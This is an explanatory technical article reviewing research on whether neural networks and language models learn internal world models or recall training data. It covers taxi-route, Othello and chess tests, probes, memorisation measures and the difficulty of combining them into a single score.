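The network trained on random walks could tell different states apart almost perfectly. But in half of the same-state tests, it accepted a continuation after one history and rejected it after another that led to the same intersection with the same destination. It scored 100 per cent when the same-state tests covered only the next turn, so the inconsistency appeared only in longer continuations.

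Networks trained on shortest routes are likely to give legal but roundabout turns little probability, and the test counts any turn below 1 per cent as ruled out by the network. What the networks learned from their training routes could therefore lower their recall in the different-state test. This explains their same-state scores less well, since the shortest way to a destination does not depend on how the driver reached the current intersection.

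Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. Their program added a false street only when a route required one. The resulting maps had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. As a check, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan. This is good evidence that the networks' mistakes were not just occasional random errors in a system with an accurate map.

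The flaws mattered when the researchers added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. A valid route to the destination always remained.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per step | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
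| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The table gives the share of routes that were valid. A network that can find the shortest way across Manhattan but fails on most trips with a few forced detours can't be using a reliable street map. But the random-walk network handled detours well despite scoring only 0.50 on the same-state test, so a middling score on that test does not imply that a model will fail in practice. That network did have an advantage, because routes with random detours resemble the wandering routes it trained on. The detour results may therefore reflect the variety of the training data as much as the quality of any internal map.

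### Othello games and seating puzzles

The Othello results show that training on move sequences alone can produce a network that passes the same-state and different-state tests. Vafa and colleagues tested two networks from earlier research, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games, which had looked similar on the usual tests. The synthetic-game network scored 0.98 on the same-state test and at least 0.99 on both different-state measures. The championship network scored 0.00 on the same-state test, with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.27 on the different-state test. When each move had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by a random legal one, the championship network completed 5 per cent of games without an illegal move, and the synthetic-game network completed 97 per cent.

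One plausible explanation is that championship players avoid most legal moves because those moves are bad, so a network that learns from their games has little evidence about which of the moves missing from those games are illegal.

The researchers also tested eight general language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. The state of a puzzle is the set of arrangements that the statements so far leave open. "A is in seat 1, B is in seat 2" and "A is in seat 1, C is in seat 3" leave the same single arrangement open, so a model should judge any further statement the same way after either pair.

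| Model | Fully specified puzzles solved | Same-state score | Different-state recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 77% | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 98% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 98% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.56 |

All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The gap between the first column of figures and the other two is still instructive, because GPT-4 would have got full marks on a benchmark that counted only solved puzzles.

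However, a model that tracks the state but sometimes makes mistakes can get a low same-state score. The researchers tried five further statements for each pair of histories, and the pair failed if the model's judgements disagreed on any of them. Suppose a model makes independent errors in 16 per cent of its judgements. Its two judgements of a statement agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73. They agree on all five statements with a probability of 0.73⁵ = 0.21, which is GPT-4's score. GPT-4 could therefore have been tracking the state with some errors, though the score doesn't show that it was. For the taxi networks, the map drawn from artificially corrupted routes helped to settle the same question, but the puzzles had no comparable check.

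### How much the threshold matters

The 1 per cent threshold is also a choice, and it strongly affects the scores. Vafa and colleagues retested the random-walk taxi network with other thresholds, using a smaller sample.

| Minimum probability for each token | Same-state score | Different-state precision | Different-state recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
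| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

With a very low threshold, the network accepts nearly everything, so it rarely contradicts itself but can no longer tell many states apart. No threshold gives a perfect result on all three measures, which supports the conclusion that the network has not fully recovered the map. But the network scores much better at 0.01 per cent than at 10 per cent, and no fact about Manhattan determines which threshold is right. Anyone comparing two models by these scores should therefore report them at several thresholds.

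### Searching for a game that breaks the model

A newer method avoids the threshold by looking only at the move a model chooses. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call a model *sound* if, after any legal sequence of moves, it chooses a legal next move whenever one exists. One counterexample proves that a model is not sound, so they wrote programs that search for counterexamples in chess.

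The most effective program plays White against the model and wins as soon as the model makes an illegal move. For each legal move it could play, the program calculates the probability the model would give to its most likely illegal reply, then plays the move that makes this probability highest. It repeats the calculation after each legal reply.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess networks, each with 86 million parameters, using six collections of games and four training methods. None was sound, meaning that each could be led to choose an illegal move. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the largest collections chose legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 per cent of the time. But when a program playing White tried to force errors from one of these networks, which had been trained on 10 million random games to predict the next token, it forced an illegal move after 97.2 per cent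 of 1,000 openings. When White played random legal moves instead, the network made an illegal move after 67.3 per cent of the openings. Testing a model on typical games, or even on random ones, can miss many of its failures.

A network trained in the same way on 16 million human games seemed much sturdier. The program broke it after just under 39 per cent of openings from its training data. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the network was steering games towards familiar positions, so they started it from random legal openings. The program then broke it in 66.7 per cent of games after 10 random moves by each player, and in 86.4 per cent after 30 each. The rules of chess are the same in unfamiliar positions, so a network that applied them to an accurate record of the board should not have become so much worse.

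Many of the networks also suddenly became very unreliable once a game went beyond 150 moves, the maximum length of the training games. A record of the board would be just as useful after move 150, so this too suggests that the networks relied on features of the training games.

Soundness is a very strict standard. A strong chess player playing blindfolded might eventually lose track of a bishop and propose an illegal move, but that wouldn't show that the player had no picture of the board. How often a search finds a counterexample, and under what conditions, is more informative than whether it finds one at all. A failed search also can't prove that a model is sound, since a better program might find a counterexample.

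### What a model learns from a hundred examples

All these tests examine how a model continues a sequence of the kind it trained on. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how a model learns something new. A model given only a few examples has to generalise from them to other cases, and its tendency to do so in one way rather than another is its *inductive bias*. For instance, a model that has learned to represent chess games by their positions should apply what it learns from one game to any other game that reaches the same position. The paper's *inductive bias probe* tests whether it does.

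For a world with a finite number of states, the procedure is as follows.

1. Invent a task by giving each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train a copy of the model further on 100 histories with the right labels.
3. Record the labels that this copy predicts for other histories.
4. Repeat with 100 invented tasks, starting from the original model each time.

On the line, one task might assign the label 1 to positions 1 and 4 and the label 0 to the rest. If a model learns that the label for R is 0, it should also predict 0 for RLR, because both end at position 2. Across many tasks, the model should give the same label to histories that reach the same state, and often give different labels to histories that reach different states. Vafa and colleagues score the model on each of these two criteria, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

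Every network tested on a line of five positions, where staying put also counted as a move, always chose a legal next move. But the transformer, the kind of network used in most language models, scored only 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for telling positions apart. An LSTM, an older design that updates a running memory after each token, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

In Othello, all five kinds of network chose legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time. Training on the game did not improve the transformer's same-state score, which was 0.71 for an untrained network and 0.70 for a trained one, and it lowered the different-state score from 0.84 to 0.62.

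The networks seemed to group states by their legal next moves, which is the weakness described in the Connect-4 example. Positions 2, 3 and 4 on the line all allow the same moves, so a network can predict legal moves perfectly without distinguishing them. Many Othello boards also share the same legal moves, and the trained transformer separated such boards less well (0.46) than boards with different legal moves (0.63). When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

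Even so, the networks had learned something useful about the board. When trained further to predict which colour had more pieces, the transformer was right 95.6 per cent of the time if it had first learned to predict Othello moves, and 75.4 per cent if it had not. The probe scores also depend on how many examples the model gets. Going from 10 examples to 500 raised the transformer's different-state score from 0.36 to 0.85 and lowered its same-state score from 0.86 to 0.58. A low score therefore shows that the model does not readily rely on the state of the board when learning a new task, but the model may still have information about the board.

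### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The best-known use of the probe concerns planets. Kepler accurately described their orbits as ellipses. Newton later explained the orbits with a law of gravity, which also applies to other problems. Vafa and colleagues used the probe to test whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn that law.

They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in positions. But when they trained it further on small tasks based on the planets' masses, positions and velocities, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

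They also trained it to predict the force of gravity on a planet, and had a program search for the formula that best matched its predictions. Newton's law gives

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not even depend on the distance. When the researchers replaced the network with a simple method that received the true masses and positions, the program recovered Newton's law every time. The failure therefore lay in the network's predictions and not in the search for a formula.

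The network might have struggled because a planet's own mass barely affects its orbit around a much heavier sun. The positions therefore contain almost no information about that mass, which the force depends on. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true force values from each test system in the further training. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of more similar mass and again did not recover Newton's law, so the lack of information about mass weakens the result but does not fully explain it.

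A transformer that fails to learn Newton's law may still have a world model. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that transformers given a long stretch of past positions learn a model like Kepler's, based on the geometry of the whole orbit. They learn one like Newton's, based on forces, when they are given a short stretch and have some simple built-in assumptions, such as that nearby points in space should have similar representations. An ellipse describes an orbit well, though it is less useful for calculating forces. The probe can only test whether a network uses the state description the researchers chose, so a poor score may mean that the network uses another one.

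Vafa and colleagues ran a small version of the force test on three general language models of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 points in time, with the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the other 440 forces. Most of the predictions were poor, but the researchers did not tell the models that the numbers were forces. A model could have learned Newton's law from its training text and still not detect that it applied, so the experiment tests whether models identify the law unprompted in five solar systems, not whether they can use it.

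### When competence requires a model

The experiments show that a network can do one task very well without a reliable model of its world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues mathematically that an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions to reach goals, must have such a model if it can do enough different tasks.

The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. An action may have several possible results, but their probabilities never change. The agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. For every goal in a wide range, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. These goals include sequences of up to *n* steps and choices between two such sequences.

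If all this holds, anyone who can observe the agent's choices can work out roughly how its world behaves. Suppose we want to know the probability *p* that pulling a lever opens a door.

1. Offer the agent a choice between two goals. It can make the door open at most *k* times in 100 pulls, or more than *k* times. It has to show which goal it is pursuing by its first action.
2. A competent agent will pick the goal that is more likely to succeed. If *p* is 0.3, it will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is 10 and "at most *k*" when *k* is 50.
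3. Repeat this for every value of *k*. The agent will switch at around *k* = 30, which gives an estimate for *p* of 30/100.

An agent that is less than perfect may switch a little early or late. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

With *p* = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the true value if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and within about 0.02 if it can handle 1,001. For goals of two steps, the bound is 0.68, which is too wide to be useful. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent competent only at goals about the next state need not contain any information about these probabilities. This fits the Connect-4 example, where choosing a legal next move required no knowledge of the board.

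The assumptions are demanding, but the method can work even when they don't hold. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Although the agents failed completely at some goals, the researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and to worlds they can see only in part. In a world where every state looks the same, the best an agent can do on the test goals is to pick the more likely one and then move at random, and it may reach its goal without knowing it. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if the agent had to reach its goals quickly.

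In this theorem, "contain" means only that the agent's choices carry enough information to reconstruct the world's rules. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may not use a model to plan. A lookup table like Block's, with the best action for every goal and every history, would also satisfy the theorem. The theorem doesn't establish that any current language model is general enough to qualify.

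### From small networks to current language models

Most of the networks in these experiments are small and learned a single game or map, so they may be a poor guide to general language models. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, give a theoretical reason to think so. They assume that training favours simple solutions, by a particular mathematical measure. For one task, computing the answer directly from the input is then always at least as simple as representing the underlying state first. With many tasks, a network can reuse one representation of the state, and this becomes the simpler solution overall if the representation makes enough of the tasks easier.

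A general language model learns from text about many subjects, so by this argument it may be more likely to represent states than a network that only gives directions. But the result depends on the assumption about simplicity and on the network's design, and it does not show that any particular language model has learned any particular state.

Tests on newer models have so far addressed somewhat different questions. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) used a perturbation test on three models from 2025, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1. The models were given pairs of problems from the theory of computation, each with a familiar version and an unseen version of similar structure. The paper attributes the models' success mainly to memorisation.

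*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) covers more recent language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They write explicit models of games and social situations, with states, actions and probabilities. The paper compares the game models with reference models for up to three moves. Writing down the rules of a game is a different skill from keeping track of the game while playing. A language model might describe the rules of chess perfectly and still lose track of a bishop on move 40, or play legally without being able to state all the rules.

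Researchers could run same-state tests on current models without access to their internal workings, as Vafa and colleagues did with GPT-4. They would need to allow for ordinary errors, for example by comparing each model with a simulated one that tracks the state but makes errors at the same rate. They would also have to decide whether to let the model write out its reasoning, because a model that writes down the position after every move can pass by using that text. Such a pass is evidence that the network and the text together track the state, but not that the network could do so without the text.

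A harder limit is that all these tests need a known world. The 2024 tests need a complete list of states and rules, the chess search needs a program that recognises illegal moves, and the inductive bias probe needs researchers to specify the state in advance. Games, street maps and simulated planets meet these conditions. Nobody can write down the full state of a patient or a legal dispute, or list every statement consistent with it. High scores on Othello would therefore be only indirect evidence about how a model handles medicine or law.

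## Can the inside of a network show whether an answer was recalled or computed?

Two networks can give the same answers for different reasons, so behaviour alone can't fully show how a network reached an answer. Researchers with access to a network can also record its *activity*, the numbers it calculates between input and output. Most language models calculate these numbers in a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token, changes it and passes it to the next layer.

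### Reading a fact and testing whether the network uses it

A probe is a simple function that predicts a chosen fact from this activity. To build one for a single square of a game board, researchers run the network on many games and record its activity at one layer after every move. They use the rules to work out what was on the square each time, train the probe to predict this from the activity, and test it on new games.

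A powerful probe could compute the board itself, because even a network that only passes along the list of moves gives the probe everything it needs. Researchers therefore compare the result with a probe of an untrained network, whose parameters are random. Even if the probe does much better on the trained network, that network's later layers may not use the information.

To check this, researchers change the network's activity until the probe's reading changes to a different fact, keep the input the same, and let the network finish its calculation. For the robot vacuum cleaner, they would change its position on its internal floor plan and see whether it steers as if it were there, which would show that the network uses the plan.

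### The board inside an Othello network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) took both steps with a network trained only to continue lists of Othello moves. In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so the list of moves does not directly give its current colour.

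The network's first choice of move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorising games cannot explain this. There are four possible opening moves, and the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with one of them, which left out a quarter of all possible games. This copy still chose an illegal move only 0.02 per cent of the time in games it had not seen.

Linear probes, which use weighted sums, got more than 20 per cent of the squares wrong at every layer. This was not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent for an untrained network. A slightly more complex, nonlinear probe got 1.7 per cent wrong at the best layer, or about one square per board, compared with about 25 per cent for the untrained network. In a network trained on championship games, the lowest error was 9.4 per cent, or six squares per board, which is consistent with that network's poor results on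 the same-state test.

Li and colleagues then changed the activity to flip the colour of one disc in the probe's output. If the altered board had ten legal moves, for example, they compared these with the network's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the change. The change worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors against 2.59). Since no training game leads to such a board, this is strong evidence that the representation itself affects the moves.

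The need for a nonlinear probe left some doubt about whether the probe was computing part of the board state itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a linear probe is enough if it distinguishes the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, instead of black from white. The network records discs this way, so a black disc counts as "mine" before one move and "yours" before the next, and no single linear probe can pick out black discs throughout a game.

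A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right about 99.6 per cent of squares. Always guessing the most common content of a square at that point in a game would be right 61.8 per cent of the time. Nanda and colleagues could also flip a disc with simple addition:

new activity = old activity + α × direction

Here the direction is the list of numbers that the probe associates with "mine" or "yours", and α sets the size of the change. The change reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. A simple function can read the board from the network's activity, and this encoding of the board affects the output. The network therefore has a causal world model of Othello.

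But the network does not seem to rely only on its internal representation of the board. From about the middle of the game, the researchers could sometimes read the legal moves from an earlier layer than the one where they could read the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. Late in a game, most squares are full and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough. Changing the internal board still changed the predicted moves in late positions, so the network may use both the board and simpler rules.

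In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models trained on Othello moves, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They report recovering the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, so the result does not depend on one network.

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from July 2024, jylin04, JackS, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager found many rules that the network uses to work out the board, each covering a small part of it. One rule shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" if a player has moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. This is often right, and later layers correct it when it is wrong. Some neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which helps because corners are rarely available early on. The researchers could not rule out that the network also has a single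 general method, but their best guess was that it has only a collection of rules.

The earlier finding still holds, because the rules produce a record of the board. One reader pointed out in a comment below the report that an ordinary program for checking legal moves would also look like many separate local checks if a computer ran them all at once. Another noted that a network with eight layers cannot update the board one move at a time over 60 moves. A network of this kind may have to use partial rules to track a long game, and those rules could also explain why it still makes occasional illegal moves.

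### Arithmetic from many partial rules

In arithmetic, a model can use partial rules to reach an answer without any such record. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and two older models. They gave a model a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced the activity of one part of the network with its activity during a different problem, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the parts with the largest effects accounted for 96 per cent of performance on problems the model got right.

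About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent, were enough. Most of them responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One, for instance, raised the probability of answers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction fell in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the probability of answers that end in 8, and a third does the same for answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 fits all three patterns, and it is the right answer to 226 − 68, although no single neuron has done the subtraction.

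When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the sums that rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. Accuracy fell less on sums the rule did not cover. Several rules may contribute to each answer, which would explain why accuracy did not fall further.

These models were neither recalling stored sums nor working through columns of digits. But they treat multi-digit numbers as single tokens, which makes column arithmetic difficult. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

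### A direction that separates recall from reasoning

All these experiments required a separate investigation of each task. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a signal that works across subjects. They recorded a model's activity at the last token of each question and calculated

direction = average activity on reasoning questions − average activity on recall questions

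A new question's score is its position along this direction. GPT-4o had separately rated the questions from 0 for recall to 1 for reasoning. The rank correlation between the ratings and the scores was 0.84 for Llama 3 8B and 0.75 for Mistral 7B. The direction also separated the two groups in Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B.

However, the score describes the question before the model has started its answer. A mathematics problem that leaked into the training data still looks like a reasoning problem, and could get a high score even if the model then recalls the answer.

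The interventions are more informative. Pushing the network's activity towards "reasoning" raised accuracy on reasoning tests by up to 15.5 percentage points, though by less than 2 points in 7 of 12 comparisons. Pushing it the other way lowered accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in GSM8K questions, than on the original GSM8K. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models partly remembered the original questions. This is plausible, but GSM-Symbolic also contains larger numbers, so the models' answers to it may just be easier to disrupt.

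*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested whether such a direction survives further training. The study used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, with 200 mathematical and 200 factual questions. One direction sorted 99.75 per cent of the questions correctly into the two types. But a program that used only which words each question contained sorted 96 per cent correctly, so the direction may largely reflect vocabulary and subject.

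Nabi then examined a version of the model after reinforcement learning on mathematics. A newly calculated direction still sorted 99.5 per cent of the questions, but it was about 63 degrees from the old one (an average cosine similarity of 0.45). Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions would typically be within about 2 degrees of a right angle, so the old and new directions were clearly related. Anyone who used such a score would still have to recalibrate it for each version of a model. Nabi did not change the model's internal activity to test whether the model used either direction.

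### Suppressing recitation and seeing what else goes

Another approach is to remove the part of a network used to recite training text and see which other abilities get worse. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for this part using *curvature*, which describes how sharply a model's error rises when its parameters move in a given direction.

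For one memorised text, the error rises sharply in some directions, because a small change spoils the recitation. These directions differ from text to text. Suppose a direction has a curvature of 100 for one text and zero for 999 others. Its average curvature is 0.1, while a direction that every text depends on slightly, with a curvature of 1 for each, has an average of 1. Averaging therefore makes the directions that many texts depend on stand out from those that matter for only one.

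Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature from about 20 million tokens of text. In three layers of OLMo-2 7B, they kept the directions with the highest curvature, which together made up 60 per cent of the total, and removed the rest. After this edit, the share of memorised training passages that the model could recite exactly fell from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent. For famous historical quotations, the share fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent.

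| Ability | Share of original performance left after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recitation | 3–16% |

The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. It reduced accuracy much more on rare facts than on common ones. Accuracy in naming company bosses fell by 78 per cent, while accuracy in naming a country's largest city barely changed.

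The order in the table suggests a scale from recitation to reasoning, but the position of mathematics is hard to interpret. The model may have memorised sums or used precise mechanisms that few other tasks need, and removing either would have the same effect. Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate about which it was. The components that recitation depends on can also be found without curvature. A simpler edit, which removed the weakest components of some parameter tables, also reduced recitation to 3.0 per cent for the passages and 17.5 per cent for the quotations.

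Curvature has also been of limited use in image generators. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a different curvature measure gives a signal when a model is already memorising heavily, but does not show when memorisation began or how many copies of a given image were in the training data.

### Sorting memorised text by attention patterns

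A matched comparison uses probabilities to separate memorised text from predictable text. *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2026) looked for the same difference in *attention*, the calculation that sets how much each token draws on each earlier one. For a 64-token passage, these weights form a grid of 64 by 64. The researchers trained small image-recognition networks to sort grids taken from Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters.

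They labelled a passage "non-memorised" if a model could not complete the second half from the first. If it could, they labelled the passage "guess" when the ending continued a pattern or overlapped heavily with the opening, and "recall" otherwise. For example, they labelled numbered lines of drawing code "guess", and an extract from a news report that appeared 783 times in the training data "recall".

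The classifiers correctly labelled between 89 and 91 per cent of the passages in each category. They did much worse with an older four-category scheme that took the number of copies into account. Guesses depended mostly on links in the lower layers, while recall depended mostly on links between neighbouring tokens in the top layers.

The classifiers may partly have relearned the rule for "guess", because that rule uses only the text, and repetition in a text creates visible diagonal lines in the attention grid. The tests also used equal numbers of passages from each category, and false alarms would make up a larger share of the passages marked as memorised if memorised passages were rarer. The classifiers wrongly marked 10.2 per cent of non-memorised passages as memorised. If a model had memorised 100 passages out of 10,000, they would find about 97 of them but also raise about 1,010 false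 alarms.

### When a network recalls one answer and computes another

All these attempts to locate recall and reasoning assume that the two are at least partly separate. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reason to Rote* by training small networks on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers. They deliberately made 5 per cent of the answers wrong, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 (the correct sum is 5485). The networks learned nearly all the wrong answers but still solved new sums almost perfectly.

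During training, a network first gave the right answers even to the sums whose training answers were wrong, and memorised the wrong answers later. Du and colleagues checked whether the finished network still computed the right answers by applying its final step to the activity of earlier layers. At one layer, this produced the correct first digit for about half of the sums with memorised wrong answers, and the memorised digit for about 10 per cent. Always guessing the most common first digit would be right about 22 per cent of the time. By the final layer, the memorised digit had replaced the correct one almost every time.

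A second experiment used questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" A network has to identify the mentor to work out the answer, but it could recite a memorised wrong answer without doing so. When the researchers removed the mentor's identity from the network's activity, memorised answers also became less probable, though the effect was smaller than on answers the network had to work out.

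So in these networks, recall was built on computation, and a single answer could involve both. The networks had only four or eight layers and the wrong answers were artificial, so large models may behave differently. Long recited passages may be easier to separate from reasoning than a memorised answer to a sum. That would explain why Merullo and colleagues could remove most recitation and leave logical reasoning almost intact.

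### Using these methods on a frontier model

Each method produces a number, but the numbers describe different things.

| Method | What the number describes | Largest model tested | What a test of a frontier model would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board probe and intervention | How well the activity matches a known state, and whether changing it changes the output | 25 million parameters in the original network; later, general models retrained on Othello | Internal activity and a task with a known state |
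| Arithmetic neurons | How much of the accuracy a set of neurons explains | 70 billion parameters | Internal activity and a new analysis for each task |
| Recall and reasoning direction | Where a question lies on one scale | 9 billion | Internal activity and recalibration for each version |
| Curvature edit | How much of each ability survives | 7 billion | The parameters and a large sample of text |
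| Attention patterns | Which category a passage belongs to | 12 billion | Attention weights and the full training data |
| Planted wrong answers | How often the right answer is still readable | Four to eight layers | Control over the training data |

The developer of a frontier model has the parameters and the training data, so it could probably run most of these tests. Outside testers usually see only the output, so they could run none of them. We also don't know whether the findings apply to current frontier models, because the largest model in the table dates from 2024. None of the methods measures the degree to which a particular answer was recalled or worked out, which is the measure the public argument requires.

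### Can written reasoning stand in for internal evidence?

Outsiders can often read the steps a model writes before its answer instead of examining the network, but two examples from Merullo and colleagues show that these steps are weak evidence of how the model reached the answer. In one, the original OLMo model and the edited one calculated how many sheep three cities have in total. Both wrote that the cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep, and both wrote out the final sum 20 + 80 + 160. The original model answered 260 and the edited one 220. The steps before the answer did not show that the edit had damaged the model's arithmetic.

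In the other example, the edited model correctly found that "False or not (True) and False" is false, but in an earlier step it wrongly wrote that "False or not (True)" is true. A right answer can therefore follow written steps that do not support it. Merullo and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how often this happens.

Written steps can still affect the answer, because the model takes its own text as input when it writes the next token. A tester can check whether they do by changing a step and seeing if the answer changes, much as researchers check a probe. If the tester changes the 80 sheep to 90 and lets the model continue, a model that relies on that line should go on to 180 and then 290. If it still answers 260, the answer did not depend on the line. The tester has to be able to edit the text before the model continues, but does not need access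 to the network's activity. A model that answers 290 may still have used either column addition or a collection of partial rules for each sum, because the text does not record how the network got from one line to the next.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. When a model does this, testers have no written steps to change, so they have to rely on altered problems or on access to the network itself.

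## Could the measures be combined into one score, and how would the score be checked?

Someone who asks how far a language model repeats its training text probably wants a single figure, such as 30 per cent repetition and 70 per cent world model. The methods described so far give a separate figure for each aspect of a model. To combine these into one percentage, a tester would need a common unit, a defined set of tasks, and parts that add up to a whole.

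### What a single percentage would need

The measures use different units. One paragraph contained 60 bits of memorisation, a passage from a novel counted as memorised at a probability of 10⁻²¹, adding a document to the training data raised accuracy on it by 0.65, and a taxi network scored 0.10 on the same-state test. A tester could convert all of these to a scale from 0 to 100, but the result would depend on the conversion. For example, probabilities of 10⁻²¹ and 10⁻³ are both practically zero on an ordinary scale but far apart on a logarithmic one.

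Even two accuracies may not be comparable, because one set of questions may be harder than the other. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) notes that there is no clear way to account for task difficulty when averaging scores.

Bits are the most promising unit. Morris and colleagues define memorisation and generalisation so that they add up to everything a model stores about a text. The paragraph in the earlier example took 100 bits to encode with the reference model and 40 with the model under test. Suppose it takes 300 bits without any language model. Then

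total saving = memorisation + generalisation

(300 − 40) = (100 − 40) + (300 − 100)

260 = 60 + 200

Memorisation accounts for 60 of the 260 bits saved, or 23 per cent. If a cruder compression program uses 640 bits for the same paragraph, the total saving is 600 bits and memorisation is only 10 per cent of it. The result also depends on the choice of reference model. The other 77 or 90 per cent includes savings from grammar and shortcuts, so it can't all be attributed to a world model.

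A tester could instead divide the number of bits a model has memorised by the most it could memorise. A model that has memorised 0.5 bits per parameter has used 14 per cent of its capacity if the limit is 3.6 bits per parameter, as Morris and colleagues estimate, or 64 per cent if it is 0.785, as Song and Ye estimate. Song and Ye's estimate rises to 0.83 if they assume that a model with no parameters stores nothing, which seems reasonable.

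Adding up the bits for separate texts can also undercount the total. Suppose a network stores only whether two coin tosses came out the same. It has no information about either toss alone, but one bit about the pair. Morris and colleagues prove that for independent texts, the sum over single texts can be less than the total for the collection but never more.

Some answers may not divide into percentages of recall and computation. In the experiment with planted wrong sums, for example, the networks often computed the right answer and then replaced it with a memorised one.

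Finally, a score for a whole model needs a defined set of tasks, as the example of the poems and chess moves showed. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 27.0 per cent included at least some questions because they were easy to get. Only 17.1 per cent used any random sampling from a defined range of tasks. The paper gives the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

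### Two models, three weightings

Suppose a tester has found a way to put four measures on a common scale from 0 to 100, and has scored two invented models on each. A higher score always means the model is further from regurgitation, so a score of 95 for freedom from copying means that 5 per cent of the model's test outputs reproduced memorised text.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from copying | 95 | 70 |
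| Independence from single sources | 80 | 60 |
| Robustness to changes | 60 | 75 |
| State tracking | 30 | 70 |
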